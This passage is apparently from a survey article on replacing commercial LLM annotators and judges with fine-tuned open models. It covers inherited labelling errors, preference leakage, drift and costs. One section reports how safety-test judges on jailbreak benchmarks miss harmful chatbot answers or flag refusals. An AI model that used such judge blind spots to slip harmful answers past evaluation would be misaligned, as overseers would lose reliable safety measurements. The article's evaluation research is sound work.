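Student models trained on human labels again performed best. Their advantage averaged 0.042 with training sets of 42 to 840 reports and 0.022 with 1,260 to 4,200 reports. As with the cybersecurity tweets, more data narrowed the gap but did not close it. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic errors in the large models' labels.

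GPT-5.3 Chat was significantly more accurate than Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus, but the students trained on its labels were not significantly better than those trained on theirs. BERT scored lower when trained on GPT-5.3's labels than on Gemma 4's. All three students trained on Gemma 4's labels scored slightly higher than Gemma 4 itself, though the average difference over the larger training sets was not significant. When several large models all label well, a researcher may therefore gain nothing by paying for the best one, and an open-weight teacher may be good enough.

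Two points of F1 may justify labelling by hand for some uses but not for others. Weng and colleagues estimate that labelling all 4,200 training reports by hand would take 63 to 126 hours. Labels from GPT-5.3 cost about $76 and required 6 to 12 hours of work on the prompt. Once trained, ALBERT processed the 1,200 test reports in under a minute for one cent, compared with 35 minutes and $21.80 for GPT-5.3.

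Some patients had reports in both the training and the test data, which could have made the test too easy. When the team removed these 253 patients from the test set, the scores hardly changed. But all the reports came from one hospital group, and the models might do worse on reports written in a different style at another hospital.

### Judges for safety tests

Safety researchers send a chatbot harmful requests and use a judge to decide whether each answer complies. The chatbot looks safer than it is if the judge misses harmful answers (false negatives), and more dangerous than it is if the judge flags refusals or harmless answers (false positives). A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these errors a judge makes.

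HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench are public benchmarks for safety testing. The HarmBench team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B as an open judge, and StrongREJECT includes a scoring rubric for judges. People have labelled answers for all three benchmarks, but these labels are not always a fair test of fine-tuned judges. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) left such judges out of their comparison in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* because, they write, the judges had been trained on the same answers.

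*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested the HarmBench judge on 300 human-labelled examples from a different benchmark, JailbreakBench. Of these, 110 were unsafe. In one test, the judge was right 83% of the time, missed 12% of the unsafe examples and flagged 22% of the safe ones. That false positive rate is a serious problem when harmful answers are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers were harmful, at these error rates the judge would find 44 of them and also flag 209 harmless ones.

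Davis and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters as judges, without fine-tuning them. They gave each model a request and an answer, and asked whether the answer complied with the request. The table shows the judges' error rates on two groups of human-labelled answers from SORRY-Bench.

| Untuned judge | Generic refusals flagged as harmful | Substantive harmful answers missed |
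|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.9% | 73.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38.2% | 30.4% |

With the same prompt, Qwen and Ministral missed most of the harmful answers, while Gemma found more of them but flagged over a third of the refusals as harmful. On the HarmBench answers, 45% of which were harmful, the three judges' F1 ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Flagging every answer would score 0.62. With the StrongREJECT rubric, the same models still scored only 0.21 to 0.35 on the HarmBench answers, although Davis and colleagues had to choose the threshold for a harmful answer themselves.

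They got better results by instead having the model infer from the answer alone what request it fulfils, and then checking whether this matches the original request better than several similar ones. F1 on the HarmBench answers rose to between 0.54 and 0.79. The method almost never flags refusals, but it still misses many harmful answers, especially those too incomplete to reveal what the user had asked for.

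Commercial models also miss harmful answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compared open and commercial judges with human labels on 200 answers. An automated judge had confidently passed ten of the answers that people had labelled harmful. GPT-4o-mini recognised none of the ten as harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each recognised one, the same one that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had found. The open safety judge Qwen3Guard recognised two. The ten were chosen for their difficulty, so these results do not give the judges' overall miss rates.

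The commercial models differed more on answers the automated judge was uncertain about. GPT-5.6 Sol found eight of the nine harmful answers in this group and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who replaces GPT-4o-mini may therefore be replacing a rather poor judge, and close agreement with it would not be a good sign.

When nearly every judge contradicts a human label, the label may be wrong. The two annotators in *Jev-as-a-Reward* disagreed on 29 of the 200 answers, and one annotator's verdict then decided the label. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated evaluator missed 74 answers that people had labelled harmful and flagged 10 that they had labelled harmless. Reviewers relabelled these 84 answers without seeing the earlier verdicts. They agreed with the evaluator on 16 of the 74 and 2 of the 10, so more than a fifth of its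 apparent errors were human errors.

This kind of review can only raise the evaluator's score. The reviewers rechecked only the answers where the evaluator and the first labels disagreed, so any mistakes the two shared remained. Checking a random sample of the agreements as well would have given a fairer estimate.

Open judges also disagree with one another. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the open judges Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66, and each agreed less with a third judge (0.47 and 0.48). When two judges give opposite verdicts, one must be wrong. The three judges' verdicts still showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many answers. The judges may therefore be more useful for comparing chatbots than for estimating how often a particular chatbot gives harmful answers.

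### The scores side by side

The table compares each substitute or open judge with the original model, or with the closest commercial model tested if the study had no original model. F1 and accuracy are not comparable between rows.

| Study | Task | Open model | Training labels | Test items | Open model's score | Commercial model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangakis and Wolken | 14 social science tasks | BERT | 1,000 from GPT-4 | 1,000 per task | Median F1 0.59 | GPT-4: 0.59 |
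| Pangakis and Wolken | The same tasks | BERT | 1,000 human | 1,000 per task | Median F1 0.62 | GPT-4: 0.59 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 11 tasks with tweets and news | FLAN-T5 XL | 50 to 1,500 human | About 100 or more per task | Equal or better on 10 of 11 tasks | GPT-3.5, untuned |
| Carammia and colleagues | Policy area of parliamentary questions | Llama 2 7B | 1,272, checked by people | 424 (GPT-4: 1,964) | Accuracy 74.8% | GPT-4: 75.8% with 20 requests, 36.6% with one |
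| Kurniawan and colleagues | Cybersecurity tweets | CTI-BERT | 11,451 from Llama 3.3 70B | 400 | F1 0.931 | GPT-4.1-nano: 0.914 on other tweets |
| Kurniawan and colleagues | The same task | CTI-BERT | 1,497 human | 400 | F1 0.954 | GPT-4.1-nano: 0.914 on other tweets |
| Liu and colleagues | Clinical reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 95 to 391 reports, human | 714 reports in four sets | Exact match 90.0% | GPT-4: 86.1% |
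| Weng and colleagues | Negation in radiology reports | ALBERT | 4,200 reports, GPT-5.3 Chat | 1,200 reports | F1 0.972 | GPT-5.3 Chat: 0.974 |
| Weng and colleagues | The same task | ALBERT | 4,200 reports, human | 1,200 reports | F1 0.977 | GPT-5.3 Chat: 0.974 |
| *Know Thy Judge* | Recognising unsafe answers | HarmBench judge (Llama 2 13B) | – | 300 | 12% missed, 22% false alarms | – |
| *Jev-as-a-Reward* | Harmful answers that another judge had missed | Qwen3Guard | – | 10 | 2 found | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 found |

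## Which errors does a substitute inherit, and which does it add?

A substitute trained on GPT-4's labels inherits the errors that GPT-4 makes consistently. It also makes new errors, especially on texts unlike its training data. Researchers can't count either kind from the substitute's agreement with GPT-4, because agreement doesn't show which model is right when the two disagree.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

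In the first section's invented test set of 200 posts, the substitute disagreed with the original model on ten posts. It was right on five of them and wrong on five, so both models had an accuracy of 92%. The substitute's accuracy would have been 87% if it had been wrong on all ten, and 97% if it had been right on all ten. Teacher agreement would have been 95% in all three cases.

The same reasoning gives general limits. Let a be the teacher's accuracy and g the teacher agreement, with two possible labels. The models disagree on a share 1 − g of the items, and on each of these exactly one of them is right. Let x be the share of all items on which the student is right and the teacher wrong. Compared with the teacher, the student gains x and loses 1 − g − x, so its accuracy is

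a + x − (1 − g − x) = a + g − 1 + 2x.

Since x cannot be negative, the accuracy is at least a + g − 1. (If a + g is less than 1, the minimum is higher, because the teacher has too few correct labels for every disagreement to be a loss.) Since x is at most the smaller of 1 − g, the share of disagreements, and 1 − a, the share of teacher errors, the maximum accuracy is 1 − |a − g|.

Suppose the teacher is right on 850 of 1,000 items (a = 0.85) and the student agrees with it on 900 (g = 0.90). If all 100 disagreements fall on items the teacher labelled correctly, the student is right on 750. If they all fall among the teacher's 150 errors, it is right on 950. The student's accuracy can therefore be anything from 75% to 95%. If the disagreements were unrelated to the teacher's errors, it would be 78%. To match the teacher's accuracy, the student has to be right in half of the disagreements.

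At 99% agreement, the range shrinks to 84–86%, so the student can't be much better or worse than the teacher. The same limits apply with more than two labels, but the maximum is harder to reach because both models can be wrong in different ways.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Fang and colleagues distinguish random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, from systematic ones, which go in a consistent direction. Drawing a model's output at random produces random errors on ambiguous texts, while a model that scores everything too high or misreads one dialect makes systematic errors.

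Training treats random and systematic errors differently. Suppose the training data contain many posts by residents who object to the noise of a data centre, and GPT-4 labels 80% of them "against" and the rest "neutral", more or less by chance. The student minimises cross-entropy by giving such posts a 0.8 probability of being "against". Because it then picks the most probable label, it labels them all "against" and is more accurate than GPT-4 on these posts. But if GPT-4 always mistakes sarcastic praise for support, nothing in the training data corrects the error, and the student lowers its loss by making the same mistake.

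Random errors average out only if the student sees enough similar posts and does not memorise individual labels. GPT-4 must also be right more often than wrong about that kind of post. If it wrongly labelled 60% of the noise complaints "neutral", the student would label all of them "neutral" and be less accurate on them than GPT-4.

Training can also exaggerate a majority in other ways. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in fixed proportions. On questions covered in training, the models gave the larger group's answer more often than the training data did. This pattern remained when the team used the models' full probabilities, so picking the most probable answer cannot fully explain it. The exaggeration largely disappeared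 when the models reasoned before answering.

### A student that copied its teacher's error rate

A chess project shows both inherited and added errors, at a larger scale than most annotation studies. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) needed descriptions of playing style for 30 million records, each covering one player's side of a game. The teacher model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, wrote five descriptions for each of about 3 million records, based on the moves and a list of measured facts such as captures, sacrifices and when the player castled. Badanin then fine-tuned the smaller Gemma 3 1B on these descriptions to label the rest.

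A script that checked the descriptions against the measured facts found contradictions, such as a sacrifice that never happened, in 4.7% of the teacher's descriptions and 4.5% of the student's. The student always wrote the most probable text, while the teacher's outputs varied, so the student's claims about a game matched the teacher's slightly better than a second set of labels from the teacher did. Removing the teacher's random variation barely changed the error rate.

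Badanin next dropped the roughly 20% of records with at least one contradicted description and trained the student again, after which only 0.5% of its descriptions contradicted the facts. Unlike the consistency filter that Pangakis and Wolken tried, the chess script could catch errors that the teacher repeats, because it compared each description with facts measured independently of the teacher.

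The script that cleaned the training data also measured the result, and it detects only five kinds of false claim. The study has no human gold labels, so the fall to 0.5% does not show that other errors became rarer. Badanin also tried a second open teacher model, Apertus-v1.5-70B, which contradicted the facts in 16.5% of its descriptions. Students trained on a mixture of both teachers' labels did so in 14–19%. Badanin then added to Gemma's labels only the Apertus records that passed the script's check. This brought no measurable improvement over Gemma's labels alone, because Apertus had also invented events that the script could not detect.

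The student added more repetition. In samples of a million records, 58% of its short descriptions were distinct, compared with 86% of the teacher's. This repetition would not matter for a study with three fixed labels, but it could matter for one that analyses the wording of explanations.

### Leanings that a task test misses

A student can also pick up tendencies that have no visible connection with its task. In a second experiment, Liu, Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to make pairs of teachers whose opinions leaned towards opposite groups. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, on everyday reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for opinions. The team fine-tuned smaller models on the answers and then gave these students a survey.

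The students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination of student model, training test and pair of groups. This held even when the student came from a different model family, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and when the training answers were worked solutions to mathematics problems.

The team deliberately gave these teachers strong leanings, so the experiment does not show how much of GPT-4's milder leanings a normal substitute would inherit. It also measured survey answers, not labelling errors. But a researcher who codes political texts still has reason to compare error rates for posts from different political sides, since a good overall score could hide political bias on ambiguous posts.

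### Preference leakage

A tendency that a judge inherits can decide which model wins. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after a judge's bias towards models trained on outputs from that judge or a related model. Those models learn habits of style and format that the judge prefers, and the judge scores them as if they were quality.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Each set of answers was used to train one version of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5 14B. The three large models then compared these students' answers to questions from two public benchmarks, two students at a time.

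Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge than with the other student's teacher. Let W<sub>own</sub> be the student's win rate with its own teacher as judge and W<sub>avg</sub> its average win rate with the two judges. The score is (W<sub>own</sub> − W<sub>avg</sub>)/W<sub>avg</sub>, averaged over the two students. If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score would be (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 20%.

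| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large in both pairs that include Gemini and practically absent in the third, so leakage is not automatic. GPT-4o and Llama may write so similarly that neither has a distinctive student to favour.

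Leakage also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a sibling model of the same generation, and to 2.8% when it was an older model from the same company. Leakage also occurred indirectly, with a score still around 20% when a student of the judge wrote the training data for a new student.

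The judges were little better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, but a fine-tuned BERT was 82% accurate at telling which of three students had written an answer. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style reduced the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from style, although rewriting may also remove real differences in clarity.

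Li and colleagues tested prompted judges, not fine-tuned substitutes, but their definition would also cover a judge distilled from GPT-4 that scores another model trained on GPT-4's answers. Such a judge probably copies GPT-4's stylistic preferences along with its verdicts, though no one has tested how strongly. Their one real-world example is weak, with three Vicuna models ranking on average 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes.

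A researcher can check for leakage by adding a control judge from an unrelated family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, describes a test that counts a judge as biased towards its own family only if its preference exceeds the control's and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. A researcher who has human labels can also correct for leakage. Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons involving students of GPT-4 to calculate how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student than wrongly preferred its rival. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate held-out set reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Changing the prompt did not help.

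A student model can inherit only some of its teacher's quirks. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), a large ranking model learned from one judge's labels and then taught a simpler model. When a different judge assessed both, the simpler model had an nDCG of 0.771 and its teacher 0.577. The suggested explanation is that the student lacked the capacity to copy the peculiarities its teacher learned from the first judge. This fits the arithmetic above, since a student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it. But the two models also differed in design, which may account for some of the gap.

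### Fine-tuned judges away from home

The errors described so far come from the teacher. Huang and colleagues looked for errors that fine-tuning adds. Besides JudgeLM and PandaLM, they tested Auto-J, which can compare two answers or score one, and Prometheus, which scores one answer at a time. Each judge came with its own test set, and they ran all four on each other's tests. They also tested the judges on two-turn MT-bench dialogues, although the judges had been trained on single questions.

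The Prometheus column shows the correlation with the reference scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The other columns show the share of matching verdicts.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test | Two-turn dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
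| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

On their own tests, JudgeLM and Auto-J came within about three points of GPT-4, Prometheus beat it, and PandaLM was seven points behind. However, GPT-4 produced the reference labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so those results measure agreement with the teacher model. Prometheus's lead means it reproduced the earlier GPT-4 scores better than a later GPT-4 did, not that it was more accurate.

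The judges did worst when the rating format changed. Prometheus matched only 16–29% of the verdicts when choosing between two answers, below the 33% expected from guessing. When Huang and colleagues let it score each answer separately and compared the scores, it matched 45–54%. JudgeLM and PandaLM, trained only on pairs, had correlations of about 0.4 when scoring single answers. On two-turn dialogues, all four judges were 12 to 18 points behind GPT-4.

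New material in the format they were trained on was much less of a problem for the fine-tuned judges than a new format. On PandaLM's pairs, Auto-J scored higher than PandaLM did, and JudgeLM scored less than a point below PandaLM.

The judges also tended to choose polished answers over correct ones. LLMBar, a benchmark that tests for this weakness, has four sets of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges chose the right answer in 17–47% of these pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, while GPT-4 did so in 64–77%. On ordinary LLMBar pairs, the fine-tuned judges reached 53–70% and GPT-4 93.5%.

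Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on single aspects of an answer, namely whether it contained invented facts, was toxic or was safe. Auto-J was 63.1% accurate at detecting invented facts in dialogues and 87.4% accurate at detecting toxicity, compared with 84.5% and 94.5% for GPT-4. They report that rewriting the prompt for each aspect made hardly any difference, and conclude that the judges could no longer follow instructions. Most of their results show this lack of improvement, but the adapted prompt raised the accuracy of Auto-J's safety judgments from 71.8% to 86.9%.

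Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%. The examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the same test by eleven points, so this failure is not limited to fine-tuned judges. When asked to explain its verdict first, JudgeLM kept using its old format.

### A judge or a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned the judges into task-specific classifiers, which recognise patterns in one kind of input and cannot do much else. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data: Vicuna-7B generating its verdict as text, Vicuna-7B with a classification head, and DeBERTa, an encoder about a twentieth of Vicuna's size.

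On JudgeLM's data, the three models matched 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% of the labels, so Vicuna's ability to write and its much greater size barely improved agreement. DeBERTa fell clearly behind only on Auto-J's data, probably because many of those texts were too long for it. The models' verdicts had F1 scores of 83–85 against one another, compared with about 65 against GPT-4's verdicts and 68–72 against the reference labels. Because the models agreed with one another more than with their training labels, they must have shared many errors.

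This is good evidence that the training data, rather than the base model, determined what the judges did on familiar tests, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning destroyed a more general ability. In most of these tests, the team compared 7- and 13-billion-parameter judges with GPT-4, not with the same models before fine-tuning. Untuned Vicuna and Llama 2 might also have failed on LLMBar, since Zheng and colleagues had found untuned Vicuna-13B nearly useless as a judge.

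Fine-tuning can make a judge more consistent, though a consistent judge may still be wrong. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), an inconsistency score fell from 0.530 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.245 for M-Prometheus 3B, a judge fine-tuned from it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that judges fine-tuned first on labels alone behaved more like classifiers and ended up more biased than judges that first learned from a teacher's written reasoning, although both groups then went through the same reinforcement learning.

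As a remedy, Huang and colleagues suggest keeping the fine-tuned judge for the items it is sure about and sending the rest to GPT-4. They measure uncertainty by the average entropy of the judge's output,

H = −(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>t</sub>(v) log p<sub>t</sub>(v),

where T is the number of tokens in the output and p<sub>t</sub>(v) the probability of token v at position t. H is zero if the judge is certain of every token. They then subtract the entropy that the base model has for the same output, so that the result reflects what fine-tuning added and not how predictable the text is anyway.

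JudgeLM was 79.8% accurate on the half of the PandaLM test where it was most certain by this measure, compared with 67.5% on a random half. Sending the other half to GPT-4 raised overall accuracy from 68.2% to 75.1%, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4 alone. On safety comparisons, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 96.4%.

This halves the API bill, but half of the verdicts still depend on a model that the company can change or withdraw. A researcher who wants reproducible labels can give the uncertain items to people instead, an option Huang and colleagues also mention. With 50,000 posts, that would be practical only for far fewer than half of them.

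### Does the annotator need to be general?

A sociologist who labels posts about data centres works with one codebook, one format and one kind of text. A task-specific classifier suits this work, even though it could not judge a two-turn dialogue. Most of the failures Huang and colleagues found would not arise in such a study. The exception is the preference for polished answers, because a classifier of posts can rely on similarly superficial cues, such as a word that usually appears in complaints.

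Judges have less protection, since every new language model gives them new answers to assess. Developers of recent judges report that their models transfer more widely. Yang and colleagues claim this for FairJudge, which they trained on both single scores and comparisons. They also trained it on pairs of verdicts to prefer the one that was not swayed by length, order or formatting.

Its data allow a partial test of the claim, because they include the base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows agreement with the reference labels.

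| Test | Source of the test | Untuned base model | FairJudge-8B | JudgeLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM test | Same as the training data | 73.8% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| FairJudge-Benchmark-1K | Same as the training data | 66.4% | 71.5% | 69.6% |
| PandaLM test | Other answers, human labels | 69.6% | 76.8% | 66.8% |
| RewardBench | Other benchmark | 82.1% | 84.8% | 46.6% |

The first two rows provide little evidence about transfer, because Yang and colleagues built both their own benchmark and their training data from JudgeLM's records of GPT-4's scores. People checked that benchmark for leaks and formatting errors but did not relabel it. These two tests therefore mostly measure how well FairJudge learned GPT-4's verdicts from those records.

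The PandaLM result is stronger evidence, because its labels come from people and its seven-point gain is the largest in the table. On RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs, FairJudge scored 38 points higher than JudgeLM, but the base model already had all but 2.7 points of that lead. The gain over the base model was also small for judging answers about images, where FairJudge averaged 69.5% and the base model 67.2%. FairJudge did better than the base model on six of the ten image tests and worse on three.

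FairJudge transfers in the sense that fine-tuning on one source did not damage its performance elsewhere, but most of its breadth comes from a better base model. Like the older judges, it is weakest when the format changes. Its scores for single answers and its verdicts on pairs were consistent in only 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the base model. Yang and colleagues did not include GPT-4 in these comparisons and give no separate result for multi-turn dialogues, so their data cannot show that the gap Huang and colleagues measured has closed.

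A good RewardBench score may also not carry over to harder material. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested specialised judges on RewardBench and on JudgeBench, which has 620 difficult pairs from subjects such as mathematics and programming. Five of the judges scored 88–91% on RewardBench but only 56–66% on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.3 70B, with no training as a judge, scored 84% and 63%. The team's own 14-billion-parameter judge, trained only on written discussions in which several models reached the correct verdict, scored 91% and 74%. Fine-tuning it again on a few hundred labelled examples from related material raised its JudgeBench score to 78%, which suggests that even a good general judge gains from adapting to the task.

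### When new data differ from the training data

Even with a fixed codebook, the texts change. Next year's posts may discuss a law or use a slogan that did not exist when the researcher collected the training data. This is called distribution shift, or drift.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, using solutions by older, weaker models such as Gemma 2. Every judge was less accurate on solutions by newer, stronger models such as Gemma 3. The newer solutions may be harder to judge, but that cannot be the only reason, because nearly all judges trained on the newer solutions did worse on the older ones. Retraining on newer solutions always helped, by up to 7.6 points. The gain was small when the training only imitated correct verdicts and larger when the judge also learned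 from incorrect ones. Nearly all judges also did worse on new problems than on new solutions to problems from their training.

One way to look for drift without new gold labels is to compare the substitute's confidence on the original test set with its confidence on the new texts, as *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) describes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the substitute gives its chosen label a probability below 0.8 for 20% of the test posts and 30% of the new ones, the gap is at least 0.10. With 1,000 posts in each group, a gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. Running the test separately for each label can reveal a change that affects only, say, posts in favour.

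The same probabilities can be used to roughly estimate how much accuracy the substitute loses on the new posts. Suppose its accuracy on the test set was 90% and its average confidence was 95%, and its average confidence on the new posts is 91%. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) recommends basing the estimate on the change in average confidence. Confidence fell by four points, so the estimated accuracy falls by four points too, from 90% to 86%. Taking the 91% itself as the estimate would be too optimistic, because the model was already overconfident on the test set.

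Both methods fail if the model stays confident while it gets worse, as fine-tuned classifiers can. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) took a RoBERTa fine-tuned to recognise AI-written text and tested it on subject areas left out of its training. Its performance fell, yet its output probability was at most 0.05 or at least 0.95 for 99.4% of the 10,000 texts. Training several copies of the substitute and averaging their probabilities may help. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), only such ensembles were consistently less certain on texts that differed from the training data.

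A researcher can also check for drift without using the substitute, by training a second classifier to tell old texts from new ones. If the two groups are alike, it will be right about half the time on texts it has not seen. On 1,000 such texts, half of them old, an accuracy above about 53% indicates drift. *Failing Loudly* (2018) also suggests reading the texts that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. For the data-centre posts, these might all mention the new law, and the researcher could then check whether the substitute labels such posts correctly.

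*The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) points out that large drift in the texts may leave accuracy intact, while imperceptible drift can greatly reduce it if the correct label for similar texts has changed. For example, opponents of data centres may now use as a joke a phrase that supporters used sincerely last year, and comparing word patterns or the model's confidence may not reveal the change. The researcher therefore still needs people to label a random sample of each new batch. If accuracy has dropped, the researcher can train the model further on some of these posts, as long as others are kept for the next test.

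## Does fine-tuning pay when an open model can simply be prompted?

Fine-tuning costs money and work before the substitute produces its first label, and very little for each label after that. With a commercial API, the researcher pays little at the start but the same price for every label. Let F be the fixed cost of the substitute (training labels, GPU time for training and staff time), c<sub>API</sub> the price of one label from the API, and c<sub>own</sub> the cost of one label from the substitute. The substitute has paid for itself after

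N = F / (c<sub>API</sub> − c<sub>own</sub>)

items. The gold labels in the test set do not count towards F, because the researcher needs them to check either annotator.

### JudgeLM at 2023 and 2026 prices

Zhu and colleagues put the cost of their 100,000 GPT-4 judgements at about $4,000, or $0.04 each. The three minutes that JudgeLM-7B needed for 5,000 pairs on eight A100 graphics cards amount to 0.4 GPU-hours. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the 5,000 pairs cost $0.80 and c<sub>own</sub> is $0.00016. With the labels as the only fixed cost,

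N = 4,000 / (0.04 − 0.00016) ≈ 100,400.

This is almost exactly the number of training labels, because each one costs as much as each API label the student later replaces. A student trained on n API labels therefore cannot break even before it has labelled n more items, unless the study needs labels for the training items anyway. In that case, those labels drop out of F.

Staff time raises the break-even point. If preparing, training and testing the judge costs $3,000, mostly for 60 hours of work at just under $50 an hour, N rises to about 176,000 at 2023 prices. The table's 2026 figures use API prices from *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) and assume 1,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens per judgement.

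| API model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per judgement | 100,000 training labels | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | – | $0.04 | $4,000 | 176,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $0.00175 | $175 | 2.0 million |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 / $3.00 | $0.00095 | $95 | 3.9 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.00016 | $16 | none |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite costs as much per judgement as running JudgeLM (c<sub>own</sub>), so JudgeLM never recovers its upfront cost against it. Newer graphics cards would lower c<sub>own</sub>, but this would noticeably change the comparison only for the cheapest APIs, because c<sub>own</sub> is already small relative to the price difference for the others.

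Running one's own model can also cost far more than the $0.16 per 1,000 comparisons calculated above. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, put JudgeLM-7B at $8.60, over 50 times as much. They used longer texts than those JudgeLM was trained on, and may have used the hardware less fully. At $8.60, JudgeLM would cost more per judgement than any of the 2026 models in the table. Timing a few hundred items would be a useful check before relying on a break-even calculation.

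A fine-tuned model must process many more reports to break even when humans label its training data. In the radiology study by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Chat cost 1.8 cents per report and the small student model cost almost nothing. Counting only the cost of training labels, a student trained on GPT-5.3's labels breaks even after about 4,200 reports. Human labeling took an estimated 63 to 126 hours, so at $50 an hour, a student trained on human labels breaks even after 170,000 to 350,000 reports.

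API prices may not stay this low. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that OpenAI has lost billions of dollars a year, that investors subsidise its prices, and that it could charge more once users depend on its models.

### Putting many texts in one request

Researchers can also cut the API bill by putting several texts in each request. Most send one text at a time and repeat the whole codebook with each. If the instructions have I tokens and each text has t, a request with b texts uses I/b + t input tokens per text. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, a 50-token tweet uses 1,050 tokens when sent alone and 90 in a batch of 25. For a 3,000-token clinical report, the same batching saves a much smaller share, reducing the count from 4,000 to 3,040.

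Pipal and colleagues tested whether batching harms accuracy. They had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in batches of between 1 and 1,000, and compared the results with labels from trained research assistants. Six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy in batches of up to 100, while token costs fell by about 84%. In batches of 250 or more, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points, and many of their replies were unreadable.

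A single request can also cover several variables, such as a tweet's topic and its stance. With up to ten variables, all models except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of their accuracy with one. Accuracy fell further with 25, but not because the prompt was longer, since a four-variable prompt padded to the same length with background text did no worse than its short version.

Labeling 100,000 tweets on four variables takes 400,000 requests if each request covers one tweet and one variable, but only 4,000 if each covers 25 tweets and all four variables. Pipal and colleagues estimate that this reduces the cost from $337 to under $50 with a mid-priced model. When staff time makes up most of F, an 80% cut in the API price raises the break-even point about fivefold.

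The tests used only short English tweets on one subject, shuffled only once. Several models also became better at identifying topics when the batches were larger, perhaps because the other tweets showed the boundaries between categories. If so, a tweet's label depends partly on the other tweets in its request, and repeating the labelling requires the same batches.

### An untrained open model as a judge

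A researcher who mainly wants to be independent of the API can skip the training and prompt an open model. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) did this for *JailbreakBench*, their benchmark of attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. They compared six candidate judges on 300 prompt-answer pairs. Three experts had labelled 200 of these, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the other 100 were harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

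| Judge | Trained for safety judgements | Agreement with the labels | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | No | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | No | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | Yes | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench judge (13B) | Yes | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
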